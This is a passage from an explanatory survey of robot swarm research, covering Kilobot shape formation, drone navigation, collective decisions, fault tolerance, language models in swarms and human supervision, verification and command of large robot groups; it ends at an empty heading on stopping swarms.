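| MIT flyer, sunflower landing | About 1.2 g | Wire | On board | Outside | Operator with joystick | Operator | Flights of 15 and 30 seconds |
| AirPulse | 26 g | Battery | On board | On board | Keeps itself level only | Researchers | Sustained flight |
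| Bee-Nav drone | Small drone with a Raspberry Pi 4 | Battery | On board | On board, with most training on a laptop | On board, to one home | Researchers | Up to 600 m out and 150 m back |
| Cockroach with electronics | Insect plus camera pack | Food, and a battery for the electronics | Insect's senses and infrared camera | Insect's brain and electronics | Insect and operator | Rescue team | Limited by the insect and the battery |
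| Pennsylvania and Michigan microrobot | 0.21 × 0.34 × 0.05 mm | Lamp | Temperature, on board | On board, about 500 bits | On board, towards warmth | Researchers, by light | Usable for months, but only while lit |

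## Experiments with groups of robots

Nearly all swarm experiments use robots a few centimetres across or larger. The main exceptions are collectives of microscopic particles, which get most of their direction from outside. Most of the larger robots run on ordinary batteries and cheap parts, which leaves researchers free to study coordination.

### A thousand Kilobots

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard University programmed 1,024 Kilobots to arrange themselves into two flat shapes, one after the other. Each shape took about 12 hours, an average of about 42 seconds per robot.

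A Kilobot slides along on vibrating legs and cannot tell how far it has gone. It sends messages by bouncing infrared light off the table, with a range of about 10 centimetres. From the brightness of a message it can estimate how far away the sender is, but not in which direction. The robots built a shape as follows:

1. The researchers loaded the same program and a picture of the shape into every robot. They packed the robots together and placed four "seed" robots beside them to mark where the shape should begin.
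2. The seeds broadcast a number, which grew by one each time a robot passed it on. Each robot's number therefore told it roughly how many steps it was from the seeds.
3. By comparing numbers with its neighbours, a robot could tell whether it was on the outer edge of the crowd. Robots on the edge set off at random times so that they didn't all move at once.
4. A moving robot followed the edge of the group by keeping a steady distance from the stationary robots beside it.
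5. When it came within range of at least three robots that knew their coordinates and did not stand in a line, it worked out its own coordinates from its distances to them.
6. It compared its coordinates with the picture. Once inside the shape, it kept going until it was about to leave again or was next to a stationary robot with the same number. It then stopped for good, and later arrivals could measure their positions from it.

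The team proved that, with some restrictions, robots following these rules will complete any connected shape without holes. The proof assumes that the robots work properly, but when a thousand of them ran for hours, some malfunctioned. A robot with a stalled motor could block everyone behind it, and one pushed aside would broadcast the wrong coordinates. Neither robot could detect its own fault, but both faults changed the distances between neighbours in predictable ways. Neighbours could therefore send messages that prompted a stalled robot to restart its motors or a displaced one to recalculate its position.

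All the trials finished without anyone recharging or reprogramming a robot, though some of the shapes came out warped. The team also had about 100 robots form the same rectangle ten times. Accuracy was similar each time, but the robots packed together differently.

Every Kilobot stored a picture of the finished shape, so the shape itself was not emergent. Two unwanted behaviours did emerge, and the team's idealised models had predicted neither. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots, and passing robots knocked others out of line, which left sharp corners that caused more collisions.

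In National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, Rubenstein said the robots lacked an ability seen in fire ants, which form a bridge when they reach water without being shown a picture of one. He called this "a whole other level of intelligence" and said that roboticists did not really understand how to produce it.

### Drones in an office and a forest

Kilobots move on a smooth table, but in *Minimal navigation solution for a swarm of tiny flying robots* (2019), McGuire, De Wagter and colleagues sent 33-gram nano-drones into an office with no map of it. The drones could not store a detailed map, so the team adapted a "bug algorithm", in which a robot heads towards its goal, follows the edge of any obstacle, and resumes its course when the way is clear.

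Each drone left the base in a different preferred direction. When two came close, one moved aside and could change its direction to avoid searching the same area. At 60 percent battery, the drones turned back and flew towards the strengthening signal of a radio beacon at the base, which was their main outside help. In *Indoor swarm exploration with Pocket Drones*, McGuire (2019) had found in simulation that existing bug algorithms all got worse as sensor errors grew, because they relied on almost perfect position estimates.

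In five flights, a group of six drones explored 80 percent of the open rooms, and McGuire and colleagues report that an average of four drones returned. If a group lost a third of its drones on every mission and nobody replaced them, about 30 percent would remain after three missions. In a separate trial, four drones with cameras found two coloured wooden figures that stood in for victims. A later group of nano-drones used a related approach to locate a can of alcohol by its vapour.

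In 2022 a team led by Xin Zhou at Zhejiang University flew ten drones through a bamboo forest. ScienceAlert reports that the drones chose their own paths, swerving between branches and bushes and over uneven ground. The palm-sized drones used onboard cameras and computers to locate themselves and plan their flight, without satellite navigation or an outside computer.

The planning method grew out of earlier work at the same university. In *EGO-Swarm* (2020), each drone looks for a smooth path that its motors can follow, adds a penalty for any risk of collision, and adjusts the path to reduce the total penalty. The drones plan at different times and need no leader. The forest flight showed that ten drones can avoid trees and one another at once, which is harder than crossing an office slowly. But people still chose where the drones should go, and the drones didn't have to decide what to do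 once they arrived.

### Larger and more autonomous groups since 2025

The largest groups of robots today are centrally directed. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, and that an AI model called DeepFleet would coordinate the robots' routes and make their travel 10 percent more efficient. These robots are spread over more than 300 sites, so they do not form one swarm. In the same year, display companies in China flew more than 10,000 drones at once from a single computer. These shows demonstrate reliable hardware and precise timing, but the drones follow paths planned in advance.

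Leaderless swarms have grown much less. In October 2026, Zhou and Hunt still cited the 2014 Kilobots as the standard example of extreme scale. They proposed that robots switch from a central planner to local rules under stress, but this has worked only in simulation, and only when the planner runs out of computing time.

Progress has come mostly in what each robot can do. In *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation to fly drones from camera images. Several drones coordinated without exchanging messages, and a single drone flew through a real forest at up to 20 metres a second. The network ran on a $21 computer. The drones need no radio link to one another, so radio jamming would not disrupt their coordination, but an operator would need a separate link to call them back.

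### Rules that robots learn

People wrote the rules for the Kilobots and the office drones by hand. Another approach is neuro-evolution, in which a computer repeatedly alters the neural networks that control simulated robots and keeps the versions that score best. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared several popular methods in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. Most performed well in simulation, but all performed poorly on real robots, where the differences between them almost disappeared. The networks had presumably come to depend on details of the simulator.

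Researchers have tried to close the gap between simulated and real robots. One team measures real robots, builds the measurements into its simulator, and then searches thousands of simulated runs for new group behaviours that it can transfer unchanged to real robots. In 2026, Robohub announced a method of trial-and-error learning in simulation whose results carry over reliably to real swarms.

Engineers at the University of Bristol and the University of the West of England moved the evolution onto the robots. *The Engineer* reports that their robots have enough processing power to evolve new behaviour on the spot, without an outside computer. This makes the group more independent, since it can develop rules that nobody has inspected. But evolution works by improving a score, so people still set the task if they choose the score.

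### How robots choose the best of several options

Robots can make a best-of-n decision much as house-hunting bees do, by advertising good options for longer. From time to time each robot picks one of the messages it has heard and adopts the sender's choice. Researchers call this copying rule the voter model.

The arithmetic is simple for two options. Suppose that a fraction x of the robots favour option A, and that they advertise it q times as long as the others advertise B. If every robot then copies one message at random, the expected fraction favouring A becomes

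x′ = qx / (qx + 1 − x)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by q. If the swarm starts evenly split and each supporter of A advertises twice as much as each supporter of the other option (q = 2), the odds after seven rounds are 128 to 1, so more than 99 percent of the robots favour A.

Chance matters far more when only a few robots know about the better option. If a single robot in a large, well-mixed swarm finds a site that robots advertise 10 percent more, a swarm following the same rule loses the discovery about 82 percent of the time, because no other robot happens to copy it in the early rounds. So a swarm that has settled on one site can miss a slightly better one that appears later, unless robots keep finding it independently.

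Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues tested a related rule in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (2016), in which each robot adopted the majority view among its neighbours. The number of neighbours affected the result most. When each robot used the views of more neighbours, the group decided faster but less accurately.

The case for listening to fewer neighbours is stronger when conditions change. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) gave swarms the task of agreeing on the best available site and switching when a better one appeared. The robots' rules were based on the voter model (Forge Press, *Less is more*). In simulations and in experiments with 50 Kilobots, the swarm adapted better when the robots had a shorter communication range.

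The likely reason is that a discovery starts with a few robots in one place, while robots that hold the old opinion are spread throughout the group. If two of 50 robots have found the better site and every robot can hear all the others, 48 of the 49 robots that each discoverer might copy still favour the old site. A robot with a short communication range often has no other robot to copy, so it favours the better site for longer and has more time to persuade those nearby.

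The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* states that the study disproves the theory that more connections always improve the exchange of information. One counterexample is enough to disprove that theory, but it doesn't show that less communication is always better. In the congestion experiments by Soma and colleagues, a short radio range kept 150 robots from reaching any decision because too few reports got through. A designer has to know whether outdated opinions or missing reports are the bigger risk.

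Laboratory equipment also helped the Kilobots sense their surroundings. According to the code that Talamali and colleagues published, the real-robot experiments used Augmented Reality for Kilobots. This system tracks the robots with overhead cameras and sends them readings from a virtual environment, but the robots made the decision themselves.

### When partly failed robots hold back the rest

Winfield and Nembrini observe in *Safety in Numbers* that the literature claims swarms are robust more often than it supports the claim with evidence. Şahin counted robustness among the properties that a swarm should have. Engineers often describe swarms as robust by nature because they have spare robots, they have no central computer to fail, and simple robots have fewer parts that can break.

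Bjerknes and Winfield tested the claim by deliberately causing faults in a group of ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots common in research. The group had to move towards an infrared beacon, but each robot could detect only whether the beacon's light was reaching it or another robot was in the way, not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and all robots turned back towards the group when they strayed. These rules made the group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. The method needed at least five robots to work.

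The researchers then measured how long the group took to leave failed robots behind, on average over ten runs for each kind of fault.

| Fault | Average time |
|---|---|
| None, for comparison | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors, still signalling | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors, still signalling | 1,279 seconds, when the group got away at all |

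Broken robots that still signalled did more harm than dead ones because the healthy robots kept turning back to stay close to them. With two such broken robots, the group reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with them.

The time needed to break free grows in proportion to the number of robots, N, because the group's width grows with the square root of N while its speed falls by the same factor. In the trials, breaking free took about 88 seconds per robot.

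Bjerknes and Winfield estimated the reliability of a group of 40 robots at about 0.5, and reliability falls steeply as the group grows. By the same calculation, a group of ten has a 97 percent chance of getting through one recovery period, a group of 20 has an 89 percent chance, and a group of 100 would almost certainly fail. If each robot lasted 24 hours on average instead of eight, the largest group with a reliability of 90 percent would grow from about 20 robots to about 70.

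The result applies to tasks the robots do together that none could do alone. When each robot can finish its own part, as in sweeping a floor, a broken robot is mostly an obstacle to the others. The exact numbers are also specific to this algorithm. But one counterexample is enough to show that swarms are not automatically robust.

### Detecting and predicting faults

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which healthy robots recognise faulty ones and respond to them. In an earlier method, inspired by fireflies, the robots flashed in time with one another, and when one stopped, others could grab it and take it away. This works for a robot that has failed completely, but one whose motors alone have failed would keep flashing.

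Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, used internal models to let robots detect faults in one another. Each robot predicts how a healthy neighbour would behave and compares the prediction with what the neighbour does. O'Keeffe (2019), in *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms*, argued that the swarm should also identify the type of fault, because the right response depends on it. For example, restarting a robot may fix a software error but not a broken wheel.

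*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) examines swarms that deal with a declining robot before it hinders the others. This is possible because many faults develop slowly, as motors wear and sensors drift. In almost all the cases tested, acting early did at least as well as waiting for a fault and then reacting.

These remedies improve robustness by making each robot able to observe and judge its neighbours. This takes sensing and computing power that the smallest robots lack. The robots also need a standard of normal behaviour. A robot that has just received unusual but legitimate orders could look faulty to the others, and so could a Byzantine robot that sends false information.

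### Language models in robot groups

A language model can supply much of the general knowledge that simple robots lack, but how it affects the group depends on where it runs and what it decides. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024) compared two arrangements in *LLM2Swarm*. In the indirect one, a model writes and checks a control program, which the robots then run as ordinary code. The model can stay in a data centre, and an engineer can read the program before any robot uses it.

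In the direct arrangement, each robot has its own copy of a language model and uses it to plan and to talk with other robots and people. In demonstrations, these robots noticed several kinds of anomaly that nobody had described to them in advance, which is a wider ability than anything the Kilobots showed. The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept, so it gives little evidence of how often such a group would succeed.

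Ruan, Huang and colleagues made broader measurements in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm Intelligence* (2025). They put agents controlled by language models on a simulated grid, where each agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The five tasks were to chase a target, synchronise, forage, flock and move an object together. The agents managed some basic coordination but planned poorly when each knew only part of the situation. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The simulation also left out motors, batteries and unreliable sensors.

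Even a perfect score would not show that intelligence had arisen from the group, because the models could already reason and use language before anyone connected them to robots. In a swarm that runs one on every robot, each robot is already capable by itself. The swarm may still achieve more than one robot could, because its members can be in many places at once or check each other's work. To show that the group adds reasoning ability, researchers would have to compare it with a single model that had the same information and computing power, as Kim and colleagues did for software agents.

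### Collectives of microscopic particles

Physicists also make swarms from particles too small to hold a processor. They call these swarms active matter because each particle takes in energy and uses it to move. In *Intelligent matter consisting of active particles*, Jeggle and Wittkowski (2025) judge such systems against a four-part definition of intelligent matter. It must sense its surroundings, act on them, store information, and have a network that connects these functions, including feedback from its own actions.

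Active particles sense and act almost by default, since they respond to energy around them and push on the liquid and each other. They mainly lack memory, because nobody can yet mass-produce particles with artificial memories. A group might store information in its arrangement if its present pattern depends on the previous one. Jeggle and Wittkowski know of no system of active particles that has shown intelligence by this definition, because all of them still rely on training from outside.

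Most of the coordination in these collectives also begins outside them, though how much varies with the design.

| Collective | What comes from outside | What the particles do |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic particles | Energy and steering, from a magnetic field | Attract one another and move as a cluster |
| Light-driven swimmers | Energy and a direction to follow, from a lamp | Turn towards or away from the light and push on one another |
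| Particles under feedback control | Energy, sensing and every steering decision | Move as instructed and disturb their neighbours |
| Pennsylvania and Michigan microrobots | Energy and a program, from lamps | Sense and steer individually, with no direct communication |

Magnetic swarms have travelled through channels with complicated walls, and a flock of light-driven titanium dioxide particles has moved cargo much larger than any single particle. Both results depend partly on the particles attracting one another and creating currents. But an operator steers the group with the magnetic field or the lamp, and can usually stop it by switching the equipment off.

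Feedback control requires the least of the particles themselves, because a camera tracks them, a computer decides how each should move, and the apparatus steers them. In *Emergent Self-Organisation of Intelligent Active Particles*, Iyer, Goh and Gompper (2026) note that this avoids some of the limits on what a microrobot can carry. They name making microrobots that deliver cargo without an external "brain" as a key unsolved problem.

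Another line of research uses the particles as part of a computer. In "reservoir computing", researchers feed a signal into a complicated physical system, which transforms it, and train a simple program to interpret the system's response. Only the program learns. In one simulation, the signal was the path of a predator chasing a flock, and the trained program used the flock's movements to predict where the predator would go next. The predictions were best when the flock was close to the point where order breaks down. In a laboratory version, a laser drove a microscopic particle around a larger one, and researchers used several such setups together to predict a chaotic sequence of numbers. Jeggle and Wittkowski describe this field as in its infancy.

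### Whether any group has shown general intelligence

The e-pucks moving towards their beacon are probably the clearest case of a group gaining an ability that its members lack. A single robot cannot detect the beacon's direction, but five or more can travel towards it using only on-off sensors and a small difference in spacing. The ability is narrow, and somebody would have to write new rules for the robots to avoid the beacon or choose between two beacons.

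The other experiments are also limited to tasks set in advance. The Kilobots can form many shapes, but they need a picture of each one. The office drones can search an unfamiliar building, but they cannot decide that a closed door deserves more attention than an empty room. Swarms that choose among sites are given the criteria for a good site. Robots that evolve their own behaviour still do so to improve a score they are given. Each group performs its task competently, sometimes impressively, but none has shown general intelligence arising from simple units.

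Convincing evidence of swarm-like AI would require a group of simple robots to handle several unfamiliar kinds of problem without new programming, apply what it learned from one to another, and do so without an outside computer that could account for the result. Adding more robots would not be enough by itself. Nobody has shown that such a group is impossible, and ant colonies and brains show that simple parts can do a great deal together. But a brain has far more connections between its parts than any robot swarm, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrange them.

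## Tests of human supervision, verification and shutdown

A person's attention limits how many robots they can supervise effectively. This number, called fan-out, is usually estimated from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to attend to it.

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

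If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs five seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60/5 + 1 = 13 robots, serving one while the other 12 work. This number is called the fan-out. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) credit the measure to Olsen and Goodrich (2003).

In practice, 13 robots are too many for the operator, because they do not need help in an orderly sequence. If they need it at random moments, with the same average times, each waits about 12 seconds for its five seconds of attention. On average, nearly three of the 13 are waiting or getting help, although the operator is busy only 85 percent of the time.

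Real interactions also take longer than five seconds. *FleetScape* (2026) describes a mixed-reality display for supervising fleets of drones. In preliminary studies, taking manual control of a drone took about 33 seconds, and the researchers allowed five more for the pilot to grasp the situation. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. If every interaction took as long as manual control, one pilot could supervise about seven drones. The researchers tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

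*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, levelled off at about eight in an earlier study of simulated robots searching an area. That number doesn't apply generally, because fan-out depends on the task, the display and how much the robots can do alone.

### Commanding groups instead of units

An operator can order ten robots to search a building as quickly as one, if the robots can divide the work among themselves. If each group of ten needs a five-second order every minute, the operator can still handle 13 groups, or 130 robots. Taranta and colleagues explain this by command complexity, meaning how fast the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. When every robot needs its own orders, effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. It can grow faster when robots depend on one another, as when an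 operator switches back and forth between two robots pushing the corners of a box. With group orders, effort depends on the number of groups.

When robots need individual help, the number that one operator can supervise is again limited. If each of 100 robots got stuck once every ten minutes and needed 30 seconds of help, together they would need 50 minutes of help every ten minutes. Even 20 such robots would take up all of the operator's time, however efficient the group orders were.

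How well a person can control a swarm also depends on how they give it orders. Magnus Egerstedt, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had people steer one of 25 wheeled robots with a joystick to arrange the rest in a circle or a wedge. The other robots reacted to their neighbours, so leading one should have moved them all. He told Communications of the ACM that people were "overall quite pathetic at it". He then planned a system in which a person waves a wand to create a flow that nearby robots follow. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) takes a similar approach. The operator marks important regions on a tablet, and the robots work out among themselves how to spend more time there. Its developers tested it on real robots but had not yet measured how much mental effort it saved.

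### One person and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the largest field tests of supervision in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. The programme aimed to use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city, and it held six exercises at army training sites. Two teams led by defence companies built complete systems. Taranta and colleagues at Northrop Grumman report that one user on their team controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, at the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

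The other team also took measurements of the person in charge. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on two commanders who took turns and usually worked alone. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the robots on a model of the town, and could not see the real robots. When the commander gave an order, such as to inspect the outside of a building, a central program called the dispatcher picked suitable robots nearby and sent them instructions over a mobile-phone network. The robots planned their own routes. Plans prepared before the mission could launch dozens of robots with one signal. Printed tags stood in for enemies, explosives and useful information.

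A chest strap recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and background sound. An algorithm used these measurements to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 percent, were in the overload range. The busiest period came on 16 November, when the team tried to impress visitors by launching everything at once. One commander sent out 74 different physical robots in 35 minutes. Simulated robots added later brought the shift's total to 103, so the "100" in the title includes both physical and simulated robots. While the visitors watched, 16 percent of the estimates showed overload, compared with under 5 percent afterwards.

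The longest overload happened the next day, when hardly any robots were working. It lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the network was failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to a few simulated robots. Later in that shift, drones began falling from the sky in gusts of 28 miles an hour. The commander's display was not receiving the robots' positions, and without them the commander could not order the robots back. The plan had launched at 13:31, and the recall attempts began at 13:37. The other commander recalled that "we were flying blind" on another occasion, when the positions arrived at least half a minute late.

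Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!" Their evidence supports that answer for giving orders, with some qualifications. Both commanders had helped develop the system over four years. Other people watched for danger, changed batteries, reset robots that the mock enemy had disabled, and told the commander what to do next. The workload figures are also rough. The team could not measure visual workload, which was probably the largest part, and the noise meter kept failing. The algorithm that estimated workload had been trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. Its estimates averaged 47, while the commanders' own ratings averaged 33.

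For oversight, what the supervisor misses matters more than workload, but the study did not measure how many robots did the wrong thing unnoticed. A person supervising 100 robots for an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each, which may be enough to direct a mission but far too little to check it.

Supervisors can catch errors that the robots miss. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes one person supervising a fleet of robots as they explored tunnels. The designers had expected the robots to need very little human help, but in the first field trial the supervisor noticed that they sometimes misreported an object's type or location. The team later added a joystick and a way to send a robot to a chosen spot. The supervisor's workload grew with the fleet until the team improved the display.

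### When the size of the swarm changes

Robots fail, recharge or join late, so a supervisor rarely watches a constant number. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the effort from one to seven.

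People generally reported at least as much effort just after the swarm shrank by two drones as when its size stayed the same. Just after it grew by two, they reported the same amount or less. These differences disappeared when the size changed by eight or more, possibly because a sudden change makes people start afresh. But after increases that large, people named the right colour less often.

The differences were modest, and watching short clips is much easier than running a mission. Still, the results suggest that losing a few robots doesn't immediately free the supervisor's attention to deal with the loss. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people working with more active robots thought the task harder and became more emotionally aroused, particularly in longer sessions.

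### Checking group behaviour in advance

Since nobody can watch every robot closely, engineers try to find out before launch what the group will do. Most run the robots' program many times in simulation, with different starting positions and faults. But even if 1,000 simulated missions all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Simulations also include only the faults their builders thought of.

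Model checking searches exhaustively instead of sampling. An engineer describes each robot as a set of states, such as searching, carrying and returning, with rules for moving between them. A program then checks every state the group can reach and reports any that breaks a stated requirement, along with the steps that led to it. Probabilistic model checking also assigns a probability to each step and calculates how likely the group is to meet the requirement.

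A stop order makes a simple example. Suppose the operator repeats it every second, and each of 1,000 robots has a 50 percent chance of receiving each repeat. After ten seconds, any given robot is still running with a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. That sounds safe, but the chance that all 1,000 have stopped is

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.38

After 20 seconds, the chance of having stopped all 1,000 robots is 99.9 percent. This assumes that every receiver works. If each robot had a 0.1 percent chance of a dead receiver, the chance of stopping all 1,000 would never exceed 37 percent, however long the operator kept repeating the order.

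This calculation is easy because the robots do not affect one another. When they do, the program has to consider every combination of their states. If one robot can be in ten states, two can be in 100 combinations, ten in ten billion, and 100 in 10¹⁰⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real robots can have many more than ten states. The 512 bits of memory in the Pennsylvania and Michigan microrobot allow about 10¹⁵⁴.

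One shortcut is to count how many robots are in each state without tracking which ones. For 100 identical robots with ten states, this reduces 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to about 4.3 trillion, and for ten robots it leaves 92,378. Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2012) used this method in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* to study foraging robots. But a model that only counts robots doesn't record where each one is, so it cannot reveal a jam at a particular doorway.

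Researchers can also try to prove that a property holds for every swarm above a certain size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) developed a method for this in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* and applied it to robots that gather into a group. Each size doesn't have to be checked separately, but the method still requires a simplified description of the robots and their surroundings.

### NASA's asteroid swarm

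NASA researchers faced these difficulties in the early 2000s while planning a mission that never flew. The Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm, or ANTS, would have sent about 1,000 spacecraft weighing around a kilogram each to survey the asteroid belt. Most would be workers, each carrying one scientific instrument. Others, called rulers, would decide which asteroids to study, and messengers would pass information between them and Earth. The planners expected to lose 60 to 70 percent of the spacecraft, mainly in collisions.

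Radio signals take many minutes to reach the asteroid belt, so nobody on Earth could have prevented an imminent collision, and the swarm's behaviour had to be right beforehand. Christopher Rouff, Walt Truszkowski and colleagues compared four mathematical languages for describing that behaviour. One was good at representing messages, another at probabilities and priorities, a third at each spacecraft's memory, and the fourth at proving general properties. They found none sufficient alone and proposed combining features of all four. The project produced partial descriptions of the swarm and a clear account of what a better method would need, but it had no flying swarm to test them on.

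Even a complete proof about a swarm like ANTS would apply only to a model of the swarm. The real spacecraft might have a fault missing from the model, or their software might differ from it. The requirement being proved might also be wrong, for example if it ruled out collisions but allowed every worker to crowd around one asteroid. If the robots learn new rules after launch, as robots that evolve their own behaviour do, the proof may no longer apply to them.

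### Whether an observer can recognise emergence

A check on emergent behaviour also needs a way to say what counts as emergent. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that this depends on the observer as well as the system. Their example is six objects moving round a circle at equal distances and constant speed. An observer who can see only the movement cannot tell which of several mechanisms produces it:

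- The objects are parts of one rigid body, like the horses on a merry-go-round, and nothing is emerging at all.
- Each object follows its own fixed path and ignores the others.
- Each is a robot that turns one way when it sees another robot ahead and the other way when it does not, and the circle results from these reactions.
- Each is a robot with a program written to keep it on a circle around a target and at the right distance from its neighbours.

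Two observers with different knowledge could therefore classify the same movement differently. Some researchers disagree, holding that whether a property is emergent does not depend on what anyone knows about it. Vega and Nowzari accept that the pattern itself can be measured, but they consider the judgement about how it arose subjective. In their framework, the group counts as circling if its average speed is above zero and every member is equally far from the centre.

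This limits what an inspector can learn by watching, because the four circles would react differently to a fault or a new order even though they look identical while everything works. Removing one object could help tell them apart, since robots that react to one another might close the gap, while objects on fixed paths would not. But to predict how a swarm will behave in new conditions, an inspector needs its programs as well as its flight records.

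Vega and Nowzari recommend that people still guide swarms from above, in combination with local rules that reliably produce the same behaviour, much as a sheepdog directs a flock without controlling each sheep. A human operator could then learn how the swarm responds to guidance without having to predict what every robot will do.

### Robots that send false information

Checks before launch cannot rule out that a robot will later break or come under an attacker's control. A robot that sends false information is called Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In that paper, Lamport, Shostak and Pease described generals trying to agree on a plan while traitors among them sent conflicting messages. They proved that, without unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors. A group of 100 robots could therefore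 tolerate up to 33 Byzantine robots, if its membership were fixed and the robots could exchange enough messages.

A simpler defence is for each robot to ignore extreme reports. Suppose a robot measures a temperature of 21 degrees and its neighbours report 20, 21, 22 and 90. If it averages all five numbers, it gets almost 35 degrees. If it first discards the highest and lowest reports from its neighbours, it gets about 21. This protects it against one neighbour sending false reports, but two that both report 90 would still raise the average. A robot can also keep its false reports just inside the normal range and slowly shift the group's estimate.

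*Robot Swarms Neutralize Harmful Byzantine Robots Using a Blockchain-Based Token Economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a swarm that penalized robots for false reports. The robots had to estimate what share of a floor was white, and each robot deposited digital tokens whenever it submitted an estimate. If the estimate was close enough to those the group had accepted, the robot got its deposit back with a reward. Otherwise it lost the deposit. A robot that kept sending bad estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

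The robots kept the accounts on a blockchain, a shared record that each of them stored and updated, so they did not need a central bank. A robot couldn't easily gain influence by pretending to be many robots, because each new identity would need its own tokens. The method limited the damage from Byzantine robots in experiments with up to 24 physical robots, and the researchers tested larger groups in simulation.

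The token system scores a report by its agreement with others, so it works only while most of the accepted reports are accurate. If most of the robots had the same camera fault, they would reward one another and exclude the few that were right. The system also controls only information, so a robot with no tokens left can still block a corridor. Running a blockchain takes a computer far larger than a microrobot can carry.

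Robots that accept a stop order only when their neighbours agree with it may reject a genuine one. It is safer to skip this check for stop orders and instead require a digital signature that only the operator can produce. The operator then has to protect the signing key, since anyone who stole it could stop the swarm.

### Who commands the swarm

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, distinguished four ways to command a swarm in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014). Under central control, every robot reports to one planner, which assigns its task. In a hierarchy, the planner directs squad leaders, which direct the other robots. Under consensus, robots exchange messages and agree on a plan by voting or bidding for tasks. In emergent coordination, each robot reacts to those around it, without an overall plan.

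Centrally directed swarms use the first model. Swarms of capable units can use a hierarchy or consensus. Swarms of simple units mostly rely on emergent coordination, although Kilobots can also vote by copying one another's choices.

| Command model | Who can see the plan | Who can change it | What stops it if the link fails | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The operator, in one place | The operator, for all robots at once | The lack of new orders, unless the robots have a fallback program | The operator and the planner's designer, if the records are good |
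| Hierarchy | The commander sees the goals and the squad leaders hold the details | The commander, through the squad leaders | A stop rule in each squad | The commander and the designer of the squad leaders' software |
| Consensus | Anyone who can read the robots' messages, once they agree | Whoever can change the goals or the voting rules | Limits built into each robot, or an empty battery | Mainly whoever set the goals and released the robots |
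| Emergent | Nobody, since no plan exists | Whoever can reprogram the robots or alter their surroundings | Limits built into each robot, or an empty battery | The designer and whoever released the robots, though the cause is hard to trace |

The two OFFSET systems show how the choice of communication network affects control. Adams and colleagues' robots could communicate with one another only through a base station. When the station failed, the team had to restart every robot, and nearby robots could not share their positions to avoid a collision. Northrop Grumman's robots passed messages from one to the next, so they stayed in contact without a central station. This made their network harder to disable by accident, and would also make it harder for an outsider to shut down.

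Some systems keep operating without a link to a person. According to *GURU* (2026), DARPA's CODE programme had one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. Until the link returned, the aircraft could act only on what they had on board. The designer therefore has to decide before take-off what will stop an aircraft after the link fails.

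Responsibility can be unclear even when people give every order. On the last OFFSET shift, Adams and colleagues' two commanders directed the same swarm, and the log did not record which commander gave each order. If a robot had injured someone, investigators would have had to rely on memory or video. Better logging would easily fix this, but in an emergent swarm even a perfect record might show thousands of small reactions and no order that caused the injury.

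Adams argues in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that companies will need one person to take responsibility for many drones if they want to use delivery drones on a large scale. This gives victims someone to hold to account, but it is fair only if that person can see problems in time and has the means to stop them. Otherwise, much of the responsibility belongs to the company that chose the number of drones. Weapons raise further legal questions.

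### Ways to stop a swarm

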